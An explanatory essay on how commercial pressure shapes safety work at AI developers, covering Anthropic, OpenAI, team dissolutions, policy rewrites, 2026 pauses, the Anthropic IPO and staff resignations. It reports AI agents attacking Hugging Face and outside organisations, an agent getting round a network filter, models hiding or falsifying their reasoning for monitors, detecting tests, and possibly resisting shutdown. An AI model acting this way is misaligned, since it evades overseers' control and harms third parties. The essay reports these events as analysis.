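Seven researchers and governance experts judged nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. They covered six areas, including current harms, governance and "existential safety", meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind.

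| Company | Framework, overall | Framework, governance | Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 1st, C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 2nd, C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 3rd, C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 4th |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 7th, F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | not graded |

The institute campaigns on AI risk, so low grades for everyone suit its argument, but it has a less obvious motive to distort the ranking. The ranking may partly reflect companies' willingness to take part. *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report published by NDTV, notes that four companies did not answer the survey. Three of them, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were the companies that failed. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit companies that let users download and modify their models.

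Both exercises put Anthropic first, so its reputation as the most careful developer has some support beyond its own publicity. But the index's reviewers judged all nine companies' efforts on existential safety inadequate, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports their finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. An Anthropic employee who looks only at the ranking, and not the grades, will see a company doing well and miss how much is lacking.

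### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon banned Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use. Many people outside the company admired it for this. Employees who agreed had good reason to feel that the company had lived up to how it describes itself.

The Pentagon has a serious case. Elected governments, unlike suppliers, are accountable for how their armed forces fight. An officer who depends on software in an operation can't have the vendor deciding afterwards which lawful uses it approves of. The case for Anthropic is that nobody else could set limits in time. A developer knows better than its customers how its models fail, and no law settled which decisions the armed forces could hand over to the models.

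Other critics thought Anthropic had restricted too little. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and had gradually reversed course since 2024. They criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". According to press reports cited by AFP, the US government used the company's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes a Washington Post report linking the technology to a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 girls, though the link is not established. Asked about it, Amodei said that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human made the final decision.

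That answer is consistent with a rule against letting machines decide alone whom to kill. It also exposes a weakness in the company's position, because a supplier that doesn't know how a customer used its product can't tell whether the customer kept to the limits.

The same company can look brave or complicit to its staff, depending on which outsiders they listen to. Some staff evidently weren't satisfied with the praise. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, roughly as Dutton and Dukerich would have predicted. It is unclear what terms the researchers objected to.

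### The draft federal bill

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic privately circulated a draft of a federal AI law, and the text leaked. Wiblin, who is sympathetic to the company's stated aims, was dismayed by the text.

By his account, the draft gave the federal government one way to stop a company from training a dangerous model. The Commerce Secretary would have to persuade a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would owe the government no deference. An order would lapse after 45 days, and the government would have to prove everything again to renew it.

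The draft would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or accept independent evaluation, which would have undone most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. It included a clause to end states' power to halt a dangerous model, but a drafting gap left that clause without effect.

Anthropic's defence is stronger than it appears in this summary, and Wiblin concedes much of it. Parts of the Trump administration had been openly hostile to the company all year. An official with wide discretion to stop training could use it to extract political favours while ignoring real dangers, and a demanding court procedure would guard against that. Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei admitted that the company could have handled the matter better but attributed the problem to communication, and the company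 promised to rewrite the section on state laws.

Wiblin answers that fear of a hostile president is a reason to leave some power with the states. The draft could, for example, have let state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. He also points out that even a company completely confident in itself should want someone to be able to stop its reckless competitors. This seems his strongest objection, because Anthropic justifies its existence by saying that it matters who builds the technology, and the draft would have made it hard to stop the wrong people from building it.

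Wiblin ended by asking Anthropic's employees to speak up, and predicted that the policy team would give way if employees kept up the pressure. He was trying to do deliberately what the police union had done to the Port Authority. But he could do so only after the leak, and he complained in part that circulating the draft privately had made it hard for anyone inside or outside the company to object.

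### Is safety just marketing?

"Anthropic markets themselves as the good guys," Wiblin says. Harsher critics claim that developers employ safety teams and talk about catastrophe mainly because both are good for business. A reputation for care attracts researchers and reassures customers and regulators, and warning that a product might end the world also promotes it as powerful. Claude's rise in the app charts after the Pentagon dispute is consistent with this claim. Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public gave it investors to impress as well.

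Companies can fairly reply that a commercial motive doesn't make the work fake. A filter that stops someone from getting help with a pathogen works equally well whatever the company hoped to gain by building it. Amodei's "race to the top" requires safety to be good marketing, since rivals will copy a practice only if it wins recruits or customers. A company that publicly claims to be careful also gives its staff and critics a standard to hold it to, as Anthropic found when the draft bill leaked.

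Some of the company's conduct is also hard to explain as image-making. It openly dropped its pledge to pause training, when a company that cared only about appearances might have left the pledge in print and ignored it. But California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, so the company may have had a legal reason to delete a promise it didn't expect to keep.

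Sincere and cynical people would do many of the same things while outsiders are watching, so the most informative cases are decisions that a company expected to stay private. The draft bill is one such case. It counts against Anthropic, but it concerns the company's attitude to being regulated and reveals little about how it tests models. Publishing an embarrassing test result or incident that nobody else was likely to discover would count somewhat in a developer's favour.

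Staffing records would also help test the charge that safety is mainly marketing. If the charge were true, developers would put their money into work that outsiders notice, such as papers and public demonstrations, and neglect security and monitoring, which people mostly notice when they fail. Headcounts for each team over several years would show which had grown, but the big developers don't publish them. Anthropic's transfer of more than a hundred employees to safety work would count against the charge if most of them went to security and monitoring, although the company announced the transfer publicly and may have done so partly for publicity.

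## How commercial and competitive pressure changes a team's work

Sincere people hired for a developer's safety team can end up, a few years later, doing quite different work from what they were hired to do. This is a form of mission drift, in which an organisation gradually comes to work towards something new while its stated purpose stays the same. It can happen without anyone deciding on it. A team that postpones long-term research for one urgent launch, and then for the next, may find after two years that it works only on launches.

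Sociologists use a related term, decoupling, for two kinds of gap. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a gap between policy and practice. They argued that organisations often set up departments and rules because society expects them to, and gain trust and money even if the rules don't help with the work. When the rules get in the way, managers keep them on paper and avoid looking closely at whether anyone follows them. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a gap between means and ends. An organisation may spend substantial resources doing exactly what it promised without getting closer to the result it claims to want. They expected this mostly where results are hard to measure, as in AI safety.

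Suppose Ruth, the tester from the earlier example, works for a company that promises ten weeks of testing before every launch. If she gets five days and the promise stays on the website, the company's practice doesn't match its policy. If she gets the full ten weeks but the model detects her tests and behaves well only during them, the gap is between means and ends, because the company follows its policy but the testing doesn't serve its purpose. If she spends more of the ten weeks on rude answers and less on pathogens with each launch, because customers complain about rudeness, that is drift.

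Some changes are neither drift nor decoupling. Shortening the testing period would be a justified adaptation if new automated tests found in one week everything the old ones found in ten, and the company published the comparison. If the company announced that it no longer tested for pathogens at all, it would be openly abandoning a goal, which may be worse for the world but doesn't mislead anyone.

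### Computing power: the Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. The team needed this computing power because it planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a huge scale. In its best-known experiment, published that December, a weak model supervised the training of a much stronger one, to imitate people supervising a superintelligence. The strong model ended up better than the weak one but usually fell short of its own full ability.

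When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote in a thread that Salib quotes that his team had been "struggling for compute" and finding it harder and harder to get its research done. Fortune reported the same month that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and that its allocation never came close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its own figure, so the claim rests on Leike and anonymous sources, whose accounts agree.

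The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Salib describes it as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, but it was 20% of only what the company had secured by July 2023. For example, if a company with 100 units of computing power promised a team 20 of them over four years and had 1,000 units by the end, it could keep its word by handing over 2% of what it then owned. The wording also let OpenAI deliver late. When it disbanded the team in May 2024, it could still have said that it had three years left.

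OpenAI said it would spread the Superalignment team's remaining members across its research groups to help the company meet its safety goals. Altman agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over alignment work but left for Anthropic within three months.

Salib thought it implausible that the team had simply become unnecessary. Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to prestigious work on making models more capable, he argued, and a company can't learn enough in ten months to justify closing a team it had set up against an existential threat. He concluded that either OpenAI had stopped taking the danger seriously or the people who left were deluded. This leaves out the possibility that OpenAI's managers still took the danger seriously and thought safety researchers would do better work inside other groups. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't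 explain why the team had so much trouble getting computing power.

### Testing time

Testing is the last step before a launch, so when a company is late, testers' time is the easiest to cut. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

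In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check its newest models. Testers had had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. That may well be true of tests that put the same questions to every model. It is less convincing for exploratory testing, in which people try unusual things for weeks. Cutting that work short risks missing dangerous capabilities like those the GPT-4 tester described.

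Anthropic now acknowledges the same problem, warning investors in its prospectus that new models could develop so quickly that it might not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning is about the future and isn't evidence that Anthropic has skipped any tests so far.

### Reorganisation: AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

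OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for artificial general intelligence. In October 2024 its head, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving, and OpenAI distributed the team's work among other groups. He wrote that no frontier developer, including OpenAI, was ready, that the world wasn't either, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He said he was leaving mostly to be more independent, so that he could publish more freely and be less biased, and he thought he could influence the industry better from outside. OpenAI said it supported his decision and expected to learn from his work.

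A month before Brundage left, Altman had put Joshua Achiam in charge of a new Mission Alignment team, to make sure that everything at the company, including its culture, was right for achieving the mission. The team lasted until February 2026. Achiam became "Chief Futurist", working with the physicist Jason Pruet on how the world will respond to AI, and OpenAI moved the other six or seven members to different teams. OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation" (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*).

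It is unclear whether the unit OpenAI closed was a safety team. Panda describes it as one that kept models safe and aligned with human values, while OpenAI described it as a support function that helped staff and the public understand the mission. If OpenAI is right, closing it made no model more dangerous. But a company worried about drifting from its mission would need a group to remind its several thousand people of it.

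OpenAI made two more changes in the summer of 2026. In July it placed its safety teams under an executive who also runs research. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second such merger in under two years. The disputed break-up of the preparedness team followed, though nobody seems to have lost a job over it. The objection, in Constantin's words, is that "no single team now holds the whole picture". A biology tester and a cybersecurity tester might each find a model barely acceptable, while someone who saw both results would want to hold it back. OpenAI can reply that the leads all report to one head of safety, who can look at both.

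There are good arguments for spreading safety staff across product teams. Safety staff then hear about a design while people can still change it, and engineers are more likely to listen to someone who sits near them than to a separate department that appears before a launch. But a dispersed researcher has fewer colleagues who would back an objection, and reports to a manager who has a product to ship.

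OpenAI's Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams each ended when their leaders left or changed jobs. A company's finance department, by contrast, usually survives the loss of its head. This suggests that the three teams depended on particular people who could argue for them, though some of the leaders may have moved because they saw that the company was losing interest.

### What counts as safety

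A company can change what it means by "safety" without changing its safety team's name, staff or budget. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to imagine AGI as a single moment when AI would suddenly become transformative, but now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. It took this as a reason for iterative deployment. On this view, the main way to prepare for superintelligence is to study how people misuse today's chatbot.

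This may be partly right, since researchers do learn from released models. But the definition also suits a company with products to improve. Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected that it was setting a burden of proof under which people with concerns look alarmist until they have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The approach also works badly for any failure that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

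Harm from current products is serious too. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and a safety team that ignored such cases to think about superintelligence would be hard to defend. The definition of safety has also not always moved towards everyday harms. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left the problem to its product rules, so that the framework would focus on the most severe dangers.

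Anthropic's prospectus sounds alarming compared with SpaceX's, but rather muted compared with the company's own essays. thezvi complains that in it the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering and plays down what it would sacrifice for safety. Journalists used to reading prospectuses were astonished by how much it contained about risk. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* counted about 80 of 261 pages on risk in a draft, against 38 of 277 for SpaceX, and found warnings that models might resist being shut down or behave in ways resembling blackmail.

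### Anthropic rewrites its scaling policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be, specified safeguards for each level, and pledged to pause training rather than continue without them. Many people in the AI safety movement saw this pledge as the strongest evidence that Anthropic was different from other AI developers.

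Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to stop work on a dangerous model if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. If it had such a lead, it would consider a delay. The company now publishes roadmaps of its planned safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

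Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that tests were too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for, and that it doubted any single company could meet the security standards it had set for the highest levels.

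A strict rule can make testing less honest, because everyone involved knows that an unwelcome result would shut down the company's main project, and if the test is ambiguous, they can avoid reaching that result.

But rivalry was foreseeable in 2023, and a pledge is meant to hold when keeping it is hard. The new condition is also weak. If every developer adopted it, only the leader would ever have to stop, and only when it was well ahead, so nobody would have to stop in a close race, when haste is most dangerous.

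Anthropic had been loosening its policy since at least October 2024, when a new version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model with the third level of protection, Anthropic narrowed that level's security requirements to exclude sophisticated insiders. The timing suggests that the company changed the requirement because it was about to apply. It's less clear that the pause pledge was about to apply in February 2026, but Anthropic had said that month that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research.

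Mrinank Sharma resigned two weeks before the change. The Decoder connected his departure to a series of commercial compromises, including taking money from authoritarian regimes and working with the military contractor Palantir, but Sharma didn't mention the scaling policy.

Anthropic changed its policy, which avoided the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan describe. Staff who had joined because of the pledge at least learned that Anthropic had dropped it, and could decide how to respond.

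### The pauses of 2026

Six months later both companies stopped some of their most valuable work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased model Astra wherever that work didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

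OpenAI stopped again later that month after an agent in a training run got round a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI ended that run and paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

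Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error. It later delayed its next model and moved more than a hundred employees, including engineers, to safety and security work.

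With these decisions, a company in a close race gave up weeks of training, but outsiders can't say how much this set it back. The chips may have been busy with other work in the meantime. The gap left by GPT-6.1 Astra was also short. Zvi, who writes the thezvi newsletter, noted on 19 November that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company had fixed the fault or how much of the newer model came from the older one.

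Incidents best explain the timing of the long pauses. Both companies had employed people for years to warn about agents escaping control, but the pauses began only after agents had escaped it. In 2024, OpenAI staff complained about the rushed tests of GPT-4o, and the launch went ahead on time. In most of these cases, safety staff seem to have got their way once incidents had demonstrated the risk. They still mattered, because someone has to recognise what an incident means and have a plan ready.

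The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that staff have influence, since the reported reason was an internal test and not harm to anyone outside. But OpenAI shelved the model in a month when a US senator was investigating the company, Jacob Coxon's resignation was in the news and Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI also had commercial reasons, because businesses don't want to buy an agent that acts outside its instructions, and a company whose software breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits. A better test of the safety staff's influence would be a model that customers loved but that was dangerous in a way they would never notice.

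### Anthropic becomes a public company

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and the company's shares began trading on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares and raised a record $81.3 billion. It ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

In its prospectus, Anthropic defines its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical commentary in the Los Angeles Times, counts 42 uses of the phrase and compares it with Google's early motto, "Don't be evil". Anthropic also warns investors that it may not achieve this purpose. This warning is partly legal protection, but it could help a safety team, because shareholders who bought after reading it would find it harder to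 complain about a delay.

Public investors have little direct power to force Anthropic to put profit first. The seven founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the ordinary vote, so public investors can't outvote them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, can appoint four of the seven directors. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also gives the directors legal room to accept lower profits.

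The trust also has limits. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over, say, whether to delay a model for two months of extra tests. thezvi adds that employees have a special class of votes on such matters, allocated almost entirely by how many shares they have pledged to charity. Staff who have promised to give away a fortune therefore have the most influence, and they are probably more devoted to the mission than their average colleague. He also thinks the trust looks competent at governance but not equipped to judge AI safety.

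Financial pressure is more likely to come from Anthropic's bills. The Los Angeles Times put the company's commitments for chips and data centres at roughly $500 billion, much of it payable whether or not the company uses them, and thezvi put the total at about $800 billion. Even the lower figure is about seven years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion for the quarter. The company can only pay if it keeps growing, and each postponed model makes that harder. But it held about $131 billion in cash in June, before the listing, so it could survive a delay of several months if its leaders wanted one.

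Anthropic also describes a business plan that depends on speed. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the company intends to use its models to build better ones and believes it will lose to its rivals if it can't. He also thinks the prospectus means that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the industry does. Amodei made a less conditional promise on the day of the listing. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". If the prospectus and Amodei's promise conflict, an employee can't be sure which one the company would follow.

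Amodei compared Anthropic to a driver who used to travel at 60 miles an hour, could now do 200, and chooses 90 while working out how to go faster safely. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that the non-profit METR found the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Both could be true, since the company could have sped up and still be holding back. But outsiders can measure only its actual speed, so they have to rely on Amodei's word for how much faster it could go.

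The listing also changed what staff stand to lose. NPR gives an estimate of $232 billion for the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. That is about $44 million each on average, or a good deal less if the total includes the founders, who hold more than $20 billion apiece. A tester who recommends a delay may now be lowering the value of her own savings and her friends'. But someone who never needs to work again has less to fear from disagreeing with her manager. The listing may affect loyalties outside the company just as much. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Staff whose friends and employer once made the same judgements may have to choose between them.

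### Telling adaptation from drift

Three questions help to separate a justified change from drift or decoupling:

1. Did the aim change, or only the means?
2. Did the company explain itself before the commitment began to cost it something?
3. Did a budget, and the authority to stop a launch, come with the new arrangement?

OpenAI handled the Superalignment team badly. The company said that its aim was unchanged and that other groups would carry on the work, which would mean that only its methods had changed. But its practice on computing power did not match its policy. It never publicly withdrew its promise of computing power or explained why the team was having trouble getting it. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI had not provided the promised computing budget even while the team existed. It gave reasons for the reorganisation only after the team's leaders had resigned. The team had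 no authority over launches that could pass to another group, but in September 2024 OpenAI did give a committee of its board the authority to delay a release over safety concerns, which counts in its favour.

Anthropic's change of policy is harder to judge. Its leaders say they still want to prevent a catastrophe and have given up only one means of doing so, the pledge not to build what they couldn't make safe. Someone who joined because of that pledge could fairly answer that keeping it was part of the aim. The company published its reasons along with the change, and made the change before the pledge had required it to stop work on any model, though probably not long before.

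The evidence on budget and authority is mixed. Anthropic paused some of its training in August, when it was no longer bound by its pledge, and it has moved staff to safety work. Its prospectus described that work as "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, but gave no figure for safety spending. According to an October disclosure reported by the Hindustan Times, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety. A single week can't show whether that share has grown or shrunk since Anthropic dropped the pledge. The figure also isn't comparable with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of all the computing power the company had secured, and some safety work needs people more than chips. Anthropic's leaders and board still decide whether to hold back a model, and the leaders could, with the support of enough shareholders, end the trust's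 control over the board's majority.

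## Objecting, leaving and being dismissed

Safety staff who think their company is about to do something dangerous can argue against it, resign or keep quiet. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how people make this choice.

### Hirschman's account

Hirschman studied how declining organisations discover their problems and recover. Their members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Managers notice exit quickly but have to guess at the reasons for it. Complaints show them what is wrong, but complaining takes effort and achieves nothing if nobody listens.

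Hirschman started by asking why Nigeria's railways kept performing badly even as they lost business to lorries, when competition should have forced them to improve. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, had switched to lorries first. The state also covered the railways' losses, so managers hardly felt the missing income.

An AI developer could lose its best critics in the same way, because rivals are eager to hire them. Leike, Schulman and Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic, where they could continue much the same work. OpenAI had no trouble raising money afterwards, but it had lost three experienced people who might have objected to its later decisions.

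Hirschman thought loyalty could slow this loss. A member who feels attached to an organisation waits longer before leaving and has a reason to try to improve it in the meantime. But managers listen partly because the member might eventually leave, so loyalty strengthens voice only while leaving remains a real possibility.

Loyalty can also keep people in an organisation when staying achieves nothing. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War in private but stayed in the government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, listened politely and ignored them, because everyone knew in advance what they would say. He also noticed that people can't escape some harms by leaving. If an organisation might start a war, or release a dangerous AI, its former members would suffer along with everyone else, so a member can always find a reason to stay and try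 to prevent the worst. This reason seems stronger the worse the organisation gets, and a safety researcher who relies on it may never leave.

### What it costs to leave

AI developers pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest (become the employee's for good) over several years. Someone who resigns normally loses any shares that haven't vested. For example, a new researcher given $8 million of shares, vesting evenly over four years, would give up $6 million by resigning after one year, or $18 million if the share price had tripled. A colleague three years into the same grant would lose only a quarter of it. So the people who can best afford to resign are often those who have been there longest, although Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested.

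Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* cites a Vox investigation which found that, until 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose even vested shares under exit agreements that barred them from criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would build AGI responsibly, refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the investigation, Altman said the provision embarrassed him and that the company had removed it from its recent exit papers. OpenAI then told former staff that it wouldn't enforce the old terms.

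Under those terms, an employee could complain inside the company or leave quietly, but one who left and then complained could lose a great deal of money. The silence of people who left OpenAI before the summer of 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they were content.

A researcher who resigns loses access to unreleased models and to the records of how the company trained them, as well as money. They also lose daily contact with the few people who understand the same problems. These non-financial losses hurt most for someone who took the job for the work itself.

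### Objecting from inside

Most objections happen in meetings and private messages that outsiders never see. One that became known concerns the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman from twenty House Democrats that cited a New York Times report on the matter. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

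This account reached the public third-hand, and OpenAI's executives may remember the conversation differently. But OpenAI has since provided some support for the warning. It said in October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on a replay of the events.

Employees who cannot resolve their concerns internally may object together in public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that, without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold these companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

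They asked the companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that prevent staff from criticising the company over risks;
- an anonymous way to report dangers to people outside the company, including regulators;
- a culture of open criticism;
- no retaliation against staff who go public when other ways of raising a concern have failed.

All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests they weren't confident about the last principle. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company hotline is useful for reporting a dishonest manager, but less so for complaining that the company's leaders already know about a danger and have decided to go ahead.

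Two years later, far more people signed a letter. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, staff at the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which called for governments to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Jasmine Wang, the OpenAI researcher who coined the term "pacing", put the number of signatories at 1,386 in a post that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. She guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees of frontier developers, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

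More people presumably agreed with the letter than signed it, since some people who agree with a petition never see it or don't like signing things. The letter was also easier to sign than "A Right to Warn", in which the 2024 signatories accused their own employers of silencing people. The 2026 signatories asked the government to slow down all the companies, which an employee can want while believing that their own company is the best of them.

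Two months later Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing. The letter probably helped, because it showed them that hundreds of their own staff already held this view. But in the meantime Coxon had resigned and the full report on the Hugging Face attack had come out, so the letter's own effect is hard to judge.

By November the disagreements extended to unreleased models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones. According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring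 them. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The attack on Hugging Face supports the point about internal models, because the models that carried it out were unreleased. Staff who persuaded a company not to sell a model would have prevented customers from misusing it, but not that kind of accident.

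The report shows that the disputes exist but can't show how common these views are. Two dozen people would be less than half a percent of Anthropic's workforce alone, and some of the sources worked at neither company. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that Axios named none of the employees and included no executive response to the charge about profits. The charge was awkward for Anthropic because it had listed its shares the week before. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, found the charge particularly ironic at Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI with a similar complaint.

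### Four resignations

Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Besides his complaints about computing power and "shiny products", he said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). Within two weeks OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, made up of Altman and three other directors, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Putting Altman on the committee was an odd response to Leike, whose disagreement was with the company's leaders. But the committee gained the authority to delay releases that September, so Leike's departure may have helped bring about a real change.

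In February 2026, researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other, and Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported the departures as a wave of warnings about AI's risks. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work. It also correctly said that, contrary to some headlines, he hadn't been its head of safety or in charge of its safeguards as a whole.

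Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI in February, in the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there working on how it built and priced its models, and on early safety policies. She explained her resignation in an essay for The New York Times. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that an advertising business built on these conversations would come to manipulate them. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, but expected the company to have growing reasons to break its own rules. When it announced the tests, OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig was worried about whether it would keep such promises in later years.

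David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until October 2026. According to Mint, he thought the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", and blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wanted AI companies to use the safety expertise that other industries already have. He also thought that, before building much more capable models, they needed new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its live monitoring of models, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had done both in the previous three months, though mostly after incidents.

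The four people objected to different things, and someone who shared Hitzig's worry about advertising might have had no problem with how OpenAI tested its models. But the press tends to present such departures as one story, and Robinson himself joked that resigning from OpenAI had become a cliché.

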